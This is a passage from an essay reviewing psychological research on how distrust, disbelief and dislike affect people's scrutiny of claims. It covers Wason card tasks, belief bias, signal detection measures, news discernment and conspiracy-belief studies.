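A speaker who argues against their own interests is surprising as well as trustworthy. In most research on expectations, surprise makes people think harder, but Priester and Petty's participants thought less. Petty and colleagues therefore looked for a case where a speaker would surprise people without winning their trust.

In the first experiment, 66 students read the opening of an essay by "Bill Johnston", a Black student whose parents hadn't attended his university. In one version he argued that he deserved a scholarship, and in another that a rival finalist did. In a third he argued for giving scholarships to minority students, and in a fourth for giving them to the children of alumni. All the participants were white and none were children of alumni, so they had no stake in the answer.

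Johnston surprised participants both when he favoured the rival and when he favoured the children of alumni, but only favouring the rival made him seem more trustworthy. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he favoured the rival and 0.83 when he favoured himself. They rated it at 0.87 when he favoured the children of alumni and 1.36 when he favoured his own group, which was not a reliable difference. Giving up a scholarship looks honest, but arguing against one's own group can look either fair-minded or disloyal.

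The second experiment gave 288 students the message about free tuition. When the writer recommended the programme for his own group, as people expected him to, the strength of the arguments hardly mattered. On a nine-point scale, opinions averaged 5.04 after the strong message and 4.83 after the weak one. When he recommended it for the other group, the averages were 5.94 and 4.65. Again, the difference came from people who don't much enjoy thinking.

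So people can read a claim more closely simply because they find it odd that this person is making it, even if they don't distrust the source or disbelieve or dislike the claim. Petty and colleagues measured surprise and close reading in different participants, so the link between the two is an inference, but other work fits it. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports two experiments in which people scrutinised a message more when its source had a surprising combination of traits. One experiment varied likability and expertise, and the other varied honesty and expertise.

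People may therefore look less closely at a claim from a source they distrust if the claim doesn't surprise them. If Ruth thinks that the campaign group always alleges a cover-up, another allegation won't surprise her, and she may not open the report. A report in which the regulator admitted to a cover-up would probably get her full attention, even though she trusts the regulator. The first premise looks safest when a claim comes from a distrusted source and is unusual enough to be interesting.

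### Unwelcome results

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied dislike in a set of 1992 experiments. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of one of them. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't.

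The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but only those hoping for green had reason to dislike it. They watched the strip for much longer than the others before accepting that the test had finished. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with an unwelcome result were more likely to repeat the test and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

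The result deserved doubt because the test was fake. The participants searched harder and raised more objections, pointing to irregularities in their own lives, but none of these was the actual fault. A sceptic can be right to doubt a claim and still give a list of mistaken reasons for doubting it.

In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time, stopping when they had made up their minds. The cards reflected badly on the student. According to Gilbert's account on Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept turning cards over in the hope of finding something good, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few. Here dislike led to *less* searching, because the bad news was welcome. If Ruth hated the pesticide's manufacturer more than she distrusted the campaign group, she might have accepted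 the group's report as quickly as she accepted the regulator's.

Disbelief has a similar effect on effort. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, and came up with more objections to them. Most researchers already accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine an argument, so Edwards and Smith wanted to know what people do with the extra time.

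More effort doesn't necessarily mean bias. Kunda (1990), in a review of motivated reasoning, noted that people who simply want to be right also think harder and process information more deeply. But they use the rules of inference that seem most appropriate, rather than those most likely to give a wanted answer, and the time they spend thinking doesn't show which kind of rule they are using.

### Wason's four cards

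An experimenter could test directly whether distrust makes people find more real faults by planting ten faults in a report, printing a trusted name on half the copies and a distrusted name on the rest, and counting the faults each group finds. Psychologists have often used puzzles instead, because a puzzle has a known right answer.

Peter Wason devised the best known of these in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The proposed rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The task is to name only the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

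The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too, and the rule doesn't apply to the K. Only about 20% of people get this right in a typical study. Most people see that they need the E, but many add the 4 or leave out the 7. Wason thought that people look for cards that could confirm the rule when they need the ones that could refute it. Offering money doesn't help much, but telling people to look for violations helps a little.

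Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, asked whether disliking the rule would help more. An earlier experiment had suggested it might. People imagined buying a car and tested either a rule that buyers of one make are always satisfied or a rule that they are always dissatisfied. In one case, 64% of those with the unpleasant rule picked the card equivalent to the 7, against 27% of those with the pleasant rule. But for the unpleasant rule this card read "satisfied buyer", which people tended to pick whichever rule they were testing, so they may just have preferred looking at good news.

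Dawson and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same cards. They gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire on how strong and changeable their emotions were, and used it to sort them into "high" and "low" groups of 22. The students then heard about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some had to test the hypothesis that everyone in the study with low scores had died early, and others tested the same hypothesis about high scores. Each student chose two of four cards, which stood for four of the men and read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death".

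Of the 24 students whose own group would die early if the hypothesis were true, 11 (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 (10%) of the other 20. Nearly everyone chose the first correct card, which named the group in the hypothesis. The difference came from the second, "late death", which could reveal a member of that group who had lived long.

Among students who chose the right first card, 11 of 22 in the threatened group and 2 of 15 in the unthreatened group also chose the right second one. A random second pick would have been right a third of the time. The unthreatened students did worse than that because they favoured the wrong card, presumably the "early death" card that might confirm the hypothesis. With only 22 people in the threatened group, half isn't clearly better than a third, so the threat may have done little more than remove this preference.

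The second experiment was harder to pass by luck because its 80 students could choose any number of cards. Working in twos and threes, they thought of stereotypes about groups they belonged to, and the experimenter turned one into a rule, such as "All women are bad drivers". Of the 31 students who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose exactly the right cards, compared with 16% of those who tested a negative stereotype about someone else's group. For positive stereotypes, the figures were 14% for the student's own group and 20% for someone else's.

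Both samples are small. The approximate 95% interval for the threatened students' advantage is 12 to 60 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 to 56 in the second. Both experiments found an advantage of roughly the same size. The second tested the same idea with different materials, but the same team ran both. Even a 15-point advantage would matter on a puzzle that four in five people fail.

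Dawson and colleagues set out to manipulate dislike, and their first experiment does this fairly cleanly. Chance decided which hypothesis each student tested, and a student with strong emotions had no special knowledge of how long emotional monks live. The second experiment is less clean, because a woman who drives well has good reason to disbelieve that all women are bad drivers. She only has to think of herself to find a counterexample, and so to see that the "good driver" card could refute the rule. Other experiments that Dawson and colleagues cite found that people do somewhat better on rules they know or suspect to be false, so disbelief could account for part of the result.

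Dawson and colleagues considered a related explanation, that people know the stereotypes about their own group better. They rejected it because group members had no advantage when testing positive stereotypes. But only 24 students tested a positive stereotype, and positive stereotypes don't usually make members of the group think of exceptions.

### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

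Gilovich had earlier described motivated reasoning as a switch between two questions. When people want to believe a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" The answer is nearly always yes, since all but the wildest claims have some evidence for them. When they don't want to believe it, they ask "Must I believe this?" The answer is often no, since hardly any evidence is beyond criticism. Each question sounds reasonable by itself, so people can reach the conclusion they want and still think of themselves as fair.

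Dawson and colleagues mean fairly literally that people apply different standards to claims they want to accept and claims they want to reject. In their other studies, when asked how one ought to decide the matter, people who wanted to reject a claim chose something like the "Must I?" standard, and people who wanted to accept it chose something like "Can I?". They compare the two standards to those of American courts, which acquitted O. J. Simpson in a criminal trial and found against him in a civil one. But courts fix the standard before they hear the case.

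The argument about Ruth assumes that distrust changes how much people scrutinise a claim and not the standards they apply. The card task suggests that where people look can also change. The students in the first experiment had as much time as they wanted, and the successful ones differed from the rest in the card they chose. Dawson and colleagues did not measure how long anyone took to choose it.

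A difference in where people look skews a tally of faults just as a difference in effort does, because either changes the detection rate. The two need different remedies, however. If Ruth merely read the regulator's report too quickly, she can correct this by spending another hour on it, but if she is asking "Can I believe this?", she may spend that hour collecting reasons to agree.

Dawson and colleagues also warn against treating the successful students as better reasoners. They suspect that these students were thinking "this can't be right" rather than "I should look for a card that could refute the rule". If so, the students looked in the right place without knowing why, and wouldn't necessarily do better on a next puzzle about letters and numbers, though the experiments didn't test this. Similarly, a debunker who is very good at refuting claims about alien landings may use none of that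 skill on a claim they like.

People who want to reject a claim don't always do so. Dawson and colleagues report that in their other studies, people who were reluctant to accept a claim mostly accepted it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid.

### Distrust and the search for a rule

A 1994 experiment with the cards by Fiedler and Hertel came closer to testing distrust of a source. The rule was that anyone who takes a drug called Sanotren becomes immune to AIDS, and participants read that the drug's maker might be disreputable. About 35% chose the right cards. But the experimenters had also told them to try to refute the rule, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the suspicion from that of the instruction.

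Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, studied distrust with another of Wason's puzzles. The experimenter gives the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. Most people guess that each number is two more than the last. They can then test the guess by proposing other series and hearing whether these fit the rule. Typically they propose something like 8-10-12, which fits their guess. It also fits the real rule, which is that the numbers must increase, so they don't discover their mistake. Someone who proposed 8-10-18, expecting it not to fit, would discover that the guess was wrong. Mayo and colleagues call this a negative test.

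In the first study, 347 members of an Israeli online panel answered questions about how much they trusted people in general, then wrote down a guess and six series to test it. Among the least trusting quarter, 69% included at least one negative test, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. Of the 192 people who used a negative test, 33 found the rule, but only 2 of the other 155 did. Yet the least trusting quarter did not find the rule reliably more often than the most trusting.

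Distrust led more people to use a negative test, but even among those who used one, only 17% found the rule. If the same success rates held in both quarters, going from 49% to 69% of people using such tests would raise the share who found the rule from about 9% to about 12%. With fewer than a hundred people in each quarter, the study had little chance of detecting an increase that small.

The second study manipulated distrust by showing 40 undergraduates a man's face, supposedly for a memory test, before they did the number puzzle as if to pass the time. Half saw a trustworthy-looking face and half saw a narrow-eyed one that most of them described as deceptive. Mayo and colleagues excluded two students who found the trustworthy face deceptive. Of the 20 who had seen the untrustworthy face, 12 used a negative test, compared with 3 of the other 18. Six of the 20 found the rule, compared with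 one of the 18. The difference in finding the rule just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and it would change a good deal if one or two students had done differently.

Mayo and colleagues' evidence suggests that distrust makes people more likely to test a guess by trying to disprove it. It gives weaker support to the broader claim in their subtitle, that distrust "improves performance" on the puzzle. Distrust didn't help people think of other guesses. Everyone who saw the untrustworthy face began with one of the two obvious rules, while four of those who saw the trustworthy face thought of something else. This matters for debunkers because one common fault in the case for a conspiracy theory is an overlooked innocent explanation, and nobody can find that fault without thinking of the explanation.

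The distrusted face was unrelated to the puzzle, and the guesses that people tried to refute were their own. In the first study, less trusting people were also no more likely than others to suspect a trick in the task. So the effect seems to be a general wariness that spreads beyond whatever prompted it. If distrust always worked like that, it would weaken the asymmetry between trusted and distrusted claims. Ruth would become suspicious while reading the campaign group's report, and then read the regulator's just as suspiciously. But the students saw the face only minutes before the puzzle, and the puzzle had no trusted author whose name might have put them at ease.

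### One's own argument under another name

People have a particular reason to go easy on their own arguments, since they would rarely offer ones they thought were bad. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge the same argument first as their own and then as a stranger's.

In one experiment, 237 Americans recruited online each answered five short logic problems, choosing from five possible answers and explaining each choice. They then saw each problem again, next to an answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. For one problem, the answer and explanation credited to the other participant were actually their own, and the screen showed a different answer as theirs. This substitute answer was correct if their original answer had been wrong, and a common mistake if their original answer had been right.

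When Trouche and colleagues explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The true figure was probably lower, because most of these people could not pick out the altered problem, but Trouche and colleagues excluded all of them from the main analysis. The remaining participants rejected their own arguments 56% of the time. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed the trick, and the others rejected their own arguments 58% of the time.

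People who thought they were judging a stranger's arguments rejected many of their own, which had satisfied them a few minutes earlier, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. In the first experiment they rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In the second they rejected 69% and 43%. Although they lost many sound arguments this way, the share of people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

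An extra step in the second experiment showed how little people check their own work. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed only 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones. That difference isn't reliable, so writing out their reasons did almost nothing to help them separate good answers from bad. Participants had also seen the problems twice before the trick, so it's unlikely that they improved only because they were seeing them again.

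Excluding the people who noticed probably affects the results. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered incorrectly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The analysis therefore leaves out many of the better reasoners, who would perhaps have gained less from the change of name because more of their arguments were sound.

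Of the three attitudes, this study is mostly about disbelief. Participants had no reason to think the stranger dishonest, or to wish the answer false, except that it contradicted an answer they took to be their own. The trick changed both whose argument it seemed to be and whether participants agreed with it. Trouche and colleagues are mainly interested in the combination, because ordinary disputes involve both. An earlier experiment by Cowley and Byrne, which Mayo and colleagues describe, varied only whose idea it was. People who tested the "two more than the last" rule as someone else's guess used negative tests more often than people who treated it as their own, but the difference was not reliable, so disagreement may matter more than authorship.

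People can also reject an argument without finding the fault in it. A participant could have recognised which of the two answers was right and kept it without working out where the other explanation went wrong. People can reject the theory of the underwater pyramids in the same way.

### When the argument is a proof

*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) gives some reason to doubt that people judge arguments by who makes them, although the evidence above might suggest they do. A demonstrative argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, as in a mathematical proof. The paper's four experiments examined disbelief through people's confidence in the answer that the argument challenged, and distrust by changing how trustworthy the argument's source seemed.

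People who were sure of a wrong answer were as open to a proof against it as people who were guessing. This fits the finding in Trouche, Sander and Mercier's *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that many people switched to the correct answer when given arguments against their own.

Trust in the source sometimes affected whether people accepted the argument. But their response times, and their performance on further problems requiring the same reasoning, suggested that trust changed how many times they considered the argument rather than how they judged it when they did. This supports the part of the argument about Ruth that the card task left in doubt, because here the source affected people's effort and not their standards.

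More effort doesn't always find more faults, because a sound proof has none. Someone who doesn't follow the proof at first may need a second look to see that it works, just as Petty and colleagues' closest readers were the most impressed by the strong message. If distrust makes a reader give up after one look, they will reject a good argument because they scrutinised it too little. Whether distrust helps or harms an argument therefore depends on how good the argument is and whether the reader responds by reading more or by stopping.

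The case for a conspiracy theory is rarely a proof. Trouche, Shao and Mercier tested only demonstrative arguments, which prove their conclusions, though they suggest that people may be able to judge other kinds objectively too. Ruth's reports contain both kinds. She can see that a survey with no comparison group can't show what would have happened without the pesticide, and the regulator's good name doesn't make that harder to see. To notice this fault in the regulator's report, she mainly has to turn to the page on methods. But she can't settle in the same way whether forty workers are too few, or whether those who quit were ill. On those questions she has to choose how much benefit of the doubt to give, having already decided whom she trusts.

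## Are distrustful judges more accurate?

Someone who gives distrusted claims little benefit of the doubt will reject more of them, often after finding a real fault. That doesn't make them good at telling true claims from false ones, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The pesticide may be harmful even though the campaign group's survey of forty farm workers can't establish that it is.

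A person who believed nothing would never fall for a false conspiracy theory, but would also have dismissed the true claims about Watergate. Psychologists use signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, to separate a judge's readiness to reject claims from the ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Two judges with the same ability

The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how dubious each claim is. False claims seem more dubious on average, but some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound sensible. The judge's rejection threshold is how dubious a claim has to seem before the judge rejects it, so a judge with a low threshold rejects claims that seem only slightly dubious. Sensitivity is the distance between the judge's average impressions of true and false claims, relative to how much the impressions vary.

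Call it a hit when the judge rejects a false claim, and a false alarm when the judge rejects a true one. If the impressions of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, the judge's sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A judge who rejects true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, however many claims they reject.

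Suppose that judge A rejects 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. A's d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. Judge B rejects 95% of false claims and 48% of true ones, which gives 1.65 + 0.05, or 1.70. The two are about equally good at telling claims apart, but B has a much lower threshold. How often each of them is right depends on how many of the claims are false:

| Share of claims that are false | Judge A is right | Judge B is right | Someone who rejects everything is right |
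|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 93% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 54% | 5% |

B does better than A if more than about 65% of the claims are false, so a debunker's success record depends on the mix of claims they examine. Debunkers tend to choose claims that already look false. With such a mix, a 93% record is no evidence of skill, because someone who rejected every claim unread would do better.

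The record also doesn't show the most serious mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 claims are true, B will dismiss 24 of the true ones and A will dismiss 10. If the claims are about secret plots, B will miss almost half of the real plots and may never find out. To measure a debunker's sensitivity, someone else would have to choose the claims and include enough true ones.

### How finding more faults can make a reader less accurate

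When distrust makes readers search harder for faults, it can give them better information and still make their verdicts worse. Suppose half of a set of claims are false. The case for each false claim contains ten faults, and the case for each true claim contains six, since people also argue badly for true claims. A casual reader has a 0.1 chance of finding each fault, and rejects a claim if they find even one. This reader will reject 65% of the false claims and 47% of the true ones, and will judge 59% of all the claims correctly.

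Now suppose the reader becomes suspicious and the detection rate rises to 0.6. If they still reject a claim for a single fault, they will reject nearly everything and be right only 50% of the time. If they reject a claim only after finding five faults, they will reject 83% of the false claims and 23% of the true ones, and be right 80% of the time.

People who read more closely find more faults, even in the case for a true claim, so they have to tolerate more of them. To judge how many to tolerate, they need to know roughly how many faults they would find by reading the case for a true claim just as closely. People who read closely only what they distrust have little chance to learn this.

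### Believable conclusions

Distrust could in principle change a judge's sensitivity, their threshold or both. Researchers have argued longest about which of these disbelief changes, using syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "No well-trained dogs are vicious; some vicious dogs are police dogs; therefore some well-trained dogs are not police dogs." The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every well-trained dog were a police dog. Another example is "Some judges are lazy; no lazy people are well educated; therefore some judges are not well educated." This argument is valid, though many people would doubt the conclusion.

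Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reported three experiments in which people's beliefs strongly affected their judgments, and logic had an equally large effect. Belief made more difference when the argument was invalid.

In a pretest by Ruffieux and Oswald, reported in *Distrust Facilitates Analytical Reasoning*, people accepted 77% of valid arguments and 67% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, a gap of 10 points. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 57% and 19%, a gap of 38 points. They seem to have reasoned much better about conclusions they didn't believe. *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986), a doctoral thesis, explains such results by saying that people selectively scrutinise arguments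 with unbelievable conclusions. Teaching participants at length what it means for a conclusion to follow from its premises didn't remove the effect.

If this is right, disbelief raises sensitivity. But Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that belief changes the threshold instead. They objected to subtracting one acceptance rate from the other. Judges A and B are equally sensitive, yet A's rejection rates for false and true claims differ by 60 points and B's by only 47. A change of threshold can therefore widen or narrow the gap without changing how well people reason.

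The difference in the Bern pretest remains when the rates are converted to d′, which is about 0.3 for believable conclusions and 1.1 for unbelievable ones. However, that calculation uses group averages and assumes bell curves of equal width, an assumption that is disputed. Trippas, Kellen and Singmann later reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and concluded that researchers can safely measure the effect without asking people how confident they are, as long as they use suitable statistical models.

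In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. This makes sense if disbelief prompts people to look again, since looking again won't help with an argument they already understood. The case for a conspiracy theory is usually complex, so disbelief might improve people's judgment of it. But the syllogisms test people's ability to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a conspiracy theory can be false even when its conclusion does follow.

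### Suspicion and lies

Detecting lies is closer to distrusting a source. According to research that Ruffieux and Oswald cite, laypeople tell lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suspicion might make them more accurate, or it might only make them call more statements lies.

In their first experiment, 60 students at the University of Bern did a word task on a computer. For half of them, the German word for "distrust" appeared for 13 milliseconds at a time, hidden among other letters so that they wouldn't notice it. All the students then read reports by two dog owners, each describing an incident in which their dog had bitten a person or another dog. One owner had told the truth, while the other had falsified the story as if to avoid trouble with the police.

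Of the students shown the word, 67% recognised the falsified report, compared with 37% of the others. About 90% of both groups believed the true report. At face value, d′ rose from about 0.9 to about 1.7. The distrustful students were also more likely to say they had relied on whether the report was consistent (53% against 17%), and less likely to mention whether it was plausible (13% against 40%).

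The evidence that distrust makes judges more accurate is thin. The approximate 95% interval for the improvement in spotting the lie runs from 6 to 54 percentage points. Overall accuracy was 77% for the distrustful students and 63% for the others, which was not a reliable difference. There was only one true report, and nearly everyone found it convincing. If even a suspicious reader would believe it, then students who were simply readier to call any report a lie would have caught the false one more often without misjudging the true one more often. The students also rated each report's credibility from 1 to 5, and distrust didn't reliably widen the gap between their ratings of the true report and the false one.

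The second experiment doesn't have this problem. Another 84 students saw either the same hidden word or no word, then judged twelve syllogisms. The distrustful students accepted 34% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while the others accepted 53%. The distrustful students also accepted slightly more of the valid arguments, which a lower threshold can't explain. By the group averages, they were right about 79% of the time and the others about 69%. They also took longer, roughly 29 seconds per problem compared with 25. However, when each type of argument is considered separately, the difference in acceptance rates was statistically reliable only for invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

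So distrust may improve reasoning about a short argument, as it may have in Mayo and colleagues' number puzzle. But in both cases the experimenters made people wary in general, not distrustful of the person whose argument they were judging. In Ruffieux and Oswald's pretest with 40 people, the hidden word produced more distrust on an indirect measure, but the increase in self-reported distrust wasn't quite reliable. This faint unease is very different from Ruth's settled opinion that the campaign group is dishonest.

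### News that suits the other side

There is much more evidence on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries had rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. They also erred somewhat towards doubt, as they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

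In 31 of the samples, people rated some news that suited their politics and some that suited the other side, so Pfänder and Altay could compare how people treated the two. People were much readier to doubt unwelcome news than welcome news, by 0.78 standard deviations. But they were hardly any better at telling true from false when the news was unwelcome, with a difference of 0.08 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.17. They showed no reliable leaning towards either doubt or belief for welcome news.

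This is the clearest evidence that an unwelcome claim changes the threshold while barely changing sensitivity. If someone rejects a larger share of the other side's false stories than of their own side's, they are probably rejecting more of its true stories too. They may think they are especially good at spotting the other side's false stories, because they count each one they reject as a success and don't notice the true ones they wrongly reject.

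The result doesn't isolate distrust of the source, because people may have disliked the unwelcome items or found them improbable. When Pfänder and Altay compared studies that showed the source of the news with studies that didn't, they found no reliable difference in either measure. The result also doesn't show what happens after a long search for faults, because a typical participant rated about twenty items, often just a headline with a picture. A debunker who spends a week on one story might gain sensitivity that a quick reader doesn't.

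The general leaning towards doubt may also come partly from the choice of items. Most researchers took their false news from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may well pick stories that are easy to refute. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards belief. This objection applies less to the difference between unwelcome and welcome news, since both kinds came from the same studies.

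People who see a lot of news on ordinary outlets are in a situation close to the bottom row of the table, where most of the claims are true and judge B is right only 54% of the time. Pfänder and Altay similarly suggest that rejecting true news may harm the accuracy of people's beliefs more than accepting false news does, because people see much more true news.

### Plots that happened and plots that probably didn't

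Most psychologists who study conspiracy theories ask people only about implausible ones, so participants who reject every theory get a perfect score. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) also included verified conspiracies, which are now on the official record. In its three studies, 247, 663 and 343 participants rated how much they believed 16 verified conspiracies and 16 unverified ones.

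Robson and colleagues measured discrimination with a measure related to d′ that uses the whole rating scale. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen verified conspiracy above a randomly chosen unverified one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the averages in the three studies were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63. People who believed more of the unverified conspiracies also tended to believe more of the verified ones, so much of the difference between participants was in their general readiness to believe in conspiracies.

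In the second study, Robson and colleagues sorted people into three groups. The 200 "Good Discriminators" scored at least 0.7. They divided the rest into 258 "Indiscriminate Believers" and 205 "Indiscriminate Sceptics", by whether each person leaned towards belief or disbelief. The sceptics averaged 0.56, not far above the believers' 0.51. These sceptics resemble the people Scott Alexander had in mind, who reject false theories but would have rejected a true one too.

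The groups also took tests of general knowledge, scientific reasoning and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Good Discriminators did best on all three, while the sceptics did not reliably outperform the believers on any. In the third study, the sceptics did better than the believers on scientific reasoning (6.5 questions right out of 11, against 5.6) and on resisting tempting answers, but these advantages disappeared once Robson and colleagues adjusted for the sceptics' slightly better discrimination.

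Sceptics were, on average, better judges than believers. Robson and colleagues recruited extra people who endorsed fringe theories, so the group sizes don't show how common each group is in the population. In the second study, people who rejected all four of a separate set of implausible claims averaged 0.70 on discrimination, and people who endorsed at least one averaged 0.54. People who trusted experts more also tended to discriminate better. But many people who doubt conspiracy theories are poor at telling which ones are true, and a questionnaire with only implausible theories can't identify them.

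The study's scoring favours people who trust official sources, because the conspiracies it counts as verified are the ones that the authorities now acknowledge. Anyone who believed exactly what the authorities say would get a perfect score, whether or not they would have recognised the case for a wider Watergate plot in the summer of 1972. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects beliefs formed over a lifetime. It shows what people know about plots, and only indirectly how well they would judge a new allegation.

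### Teaching people to doubt

In *True discernment or blind scepticism?*, O’Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024) used both plausible and implausible theories that were new to participants. In two studies with 1,766 participants in total, they compared four ways of making people more critical. Two were forms of "inoculation", which prepares people for misleading arguments before they meet them. "Priming" tried to put people in a critical frame of mind, and "discernment" explicitly discouraged blind scepticism about conspiracy theories.

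Inoculation made people less susceptible to the implausible theories but no better at appraising the plausible ones. Only the discernment training improved their appraisal of both. In University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*, Cian O'Mahony suggests that the usual techniques may be "merely encouraging blind rejection of all conspiracy theories". That is possible, but the experiments did not quite show it. If people had become blindly dismissive, they should have judged the plausible theories worse than before, whereas O'Mahony and colleagues report only that they did not improve.

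Inoculation has had better results in research on news. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to reject news in general. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this was a rebuttal to an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies. The question is still disputed, since other pooled analyses have found that such training mostly makes people stricter in judging news.

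The findings may be compatible if a lesson improves discrimination only among the kinds of claims it covers. Training people to recognise manipulative language may help them with a crude news story, but a plausible conspiracy theory needn't contain any. The disagreement also affects what a teacher should do. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and need different remedies. Someone like judge B has no unusual difficulty telling true claims from false ones, and a course that warned them about false claims would push their threshold in the wrong direction.

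### Whether skill solves the problem

In a meta-analysis of 31 American studies, which the Max Planck Society summarises in *Educated but easily fooled?*, people with stronger analytical skills were better at distinguishing true news from false. But they might use these skills mainly on claims they dislike. A famous experiment by Dan Kahan and three colleagues, first circulated in 2013, seemed to show this.

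It used a table of four numbers that is easy to misread. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*. Of the patients who used a new skin cream, 25 got better and 7 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 32 got better and 18 got worse. That means 78% of those who used the cream got better, compared with 64% of those who didn't. But at a glance the cream looks useless, because more people got better without it.

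Kahan's team chose numbers for which two common shortcuts both gave the wrong answer. The team presented the numbers to some of the 1,111 participants as results from a test of a skin cream, and to others as results from a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers were more likely to find the right answer about the skin cream, but on handguns they had this advantage only when the right answer suited their politics.

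The proposed explanation, "motivated numeracy", is a form of selective scrutiny. People accept the first-glance answer if they like it, and if they don't, those who can do the calculation go on to do it. Skill would then make the two political camps disagree more about the same numbers. A statistics course would mostly make someone like Ruth better at criticising the campaign group.

Later experiments support only part of this. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave students at Brown University several problems each. The students did better when the right answer suited their beliefs, but there was no sign that this gap was larger among the more numerate students. The analysis included only 55 people, nearly all of them liberal, and Ballarini and Sloman say the sample may have been too small to detect such a difference.

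Baker and colleagues gave 1,202 participants six problems each. Two had answers that suited liberals, two had answers that suited conservatives, and two had no political content. They also varied how hard the numbers were. Participants again did better when the answer suited their politics, even with easy numbers. More numerate participants did better on every kind of problem, but the gap in performance between welcome and unwelcome answers was about the same for them as for everyone else.

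This study wasn't a strict replication. By an oversight, one of the shortcuts always gave the correct answer, whereas motivated numeracy is supposed to appear when a quick answer misleads people. The participants were also more numerate than Kahan's. Baker and colleagues mention that a repeat of the original experiment with a large online sample had produced similar results. So skill could still widen the gap on very hard problems. Most of these studies found a gap that being good with numbers doesn't remove.

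Some people may also have given the answer they believed instead of the one the table supported. They might have thought that a single made-up study was no reason to change their minds about gun control, and forgotten what they were being asked. Baker and colleagues couldn't distinguish these people from those who failed to see the right answer.

Research on political syllogisms gives a little more reason to think that skill helps. ScienceBlog's *Why Certainty Makes Us Suckers for Fakery* describes a doctoral thesis by Julia Aspernas at Linköping University, based on surveys of about 2,500 people in Sweden and Britain on several kinds of misinformation. People on the left and the right were about equally likely to call an invalid argument valid when they liked its political conclusion. Those who scored high on analytical thinking were better at spotting invalid arguments whatever their politics,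 and analytical thinking seemed to help at least people on the right avoid belief bias. Setting politics aside may be easier with syllogisms than with problems that use tables, because a syllogism contains no data that a participant could dismiss as untypical.

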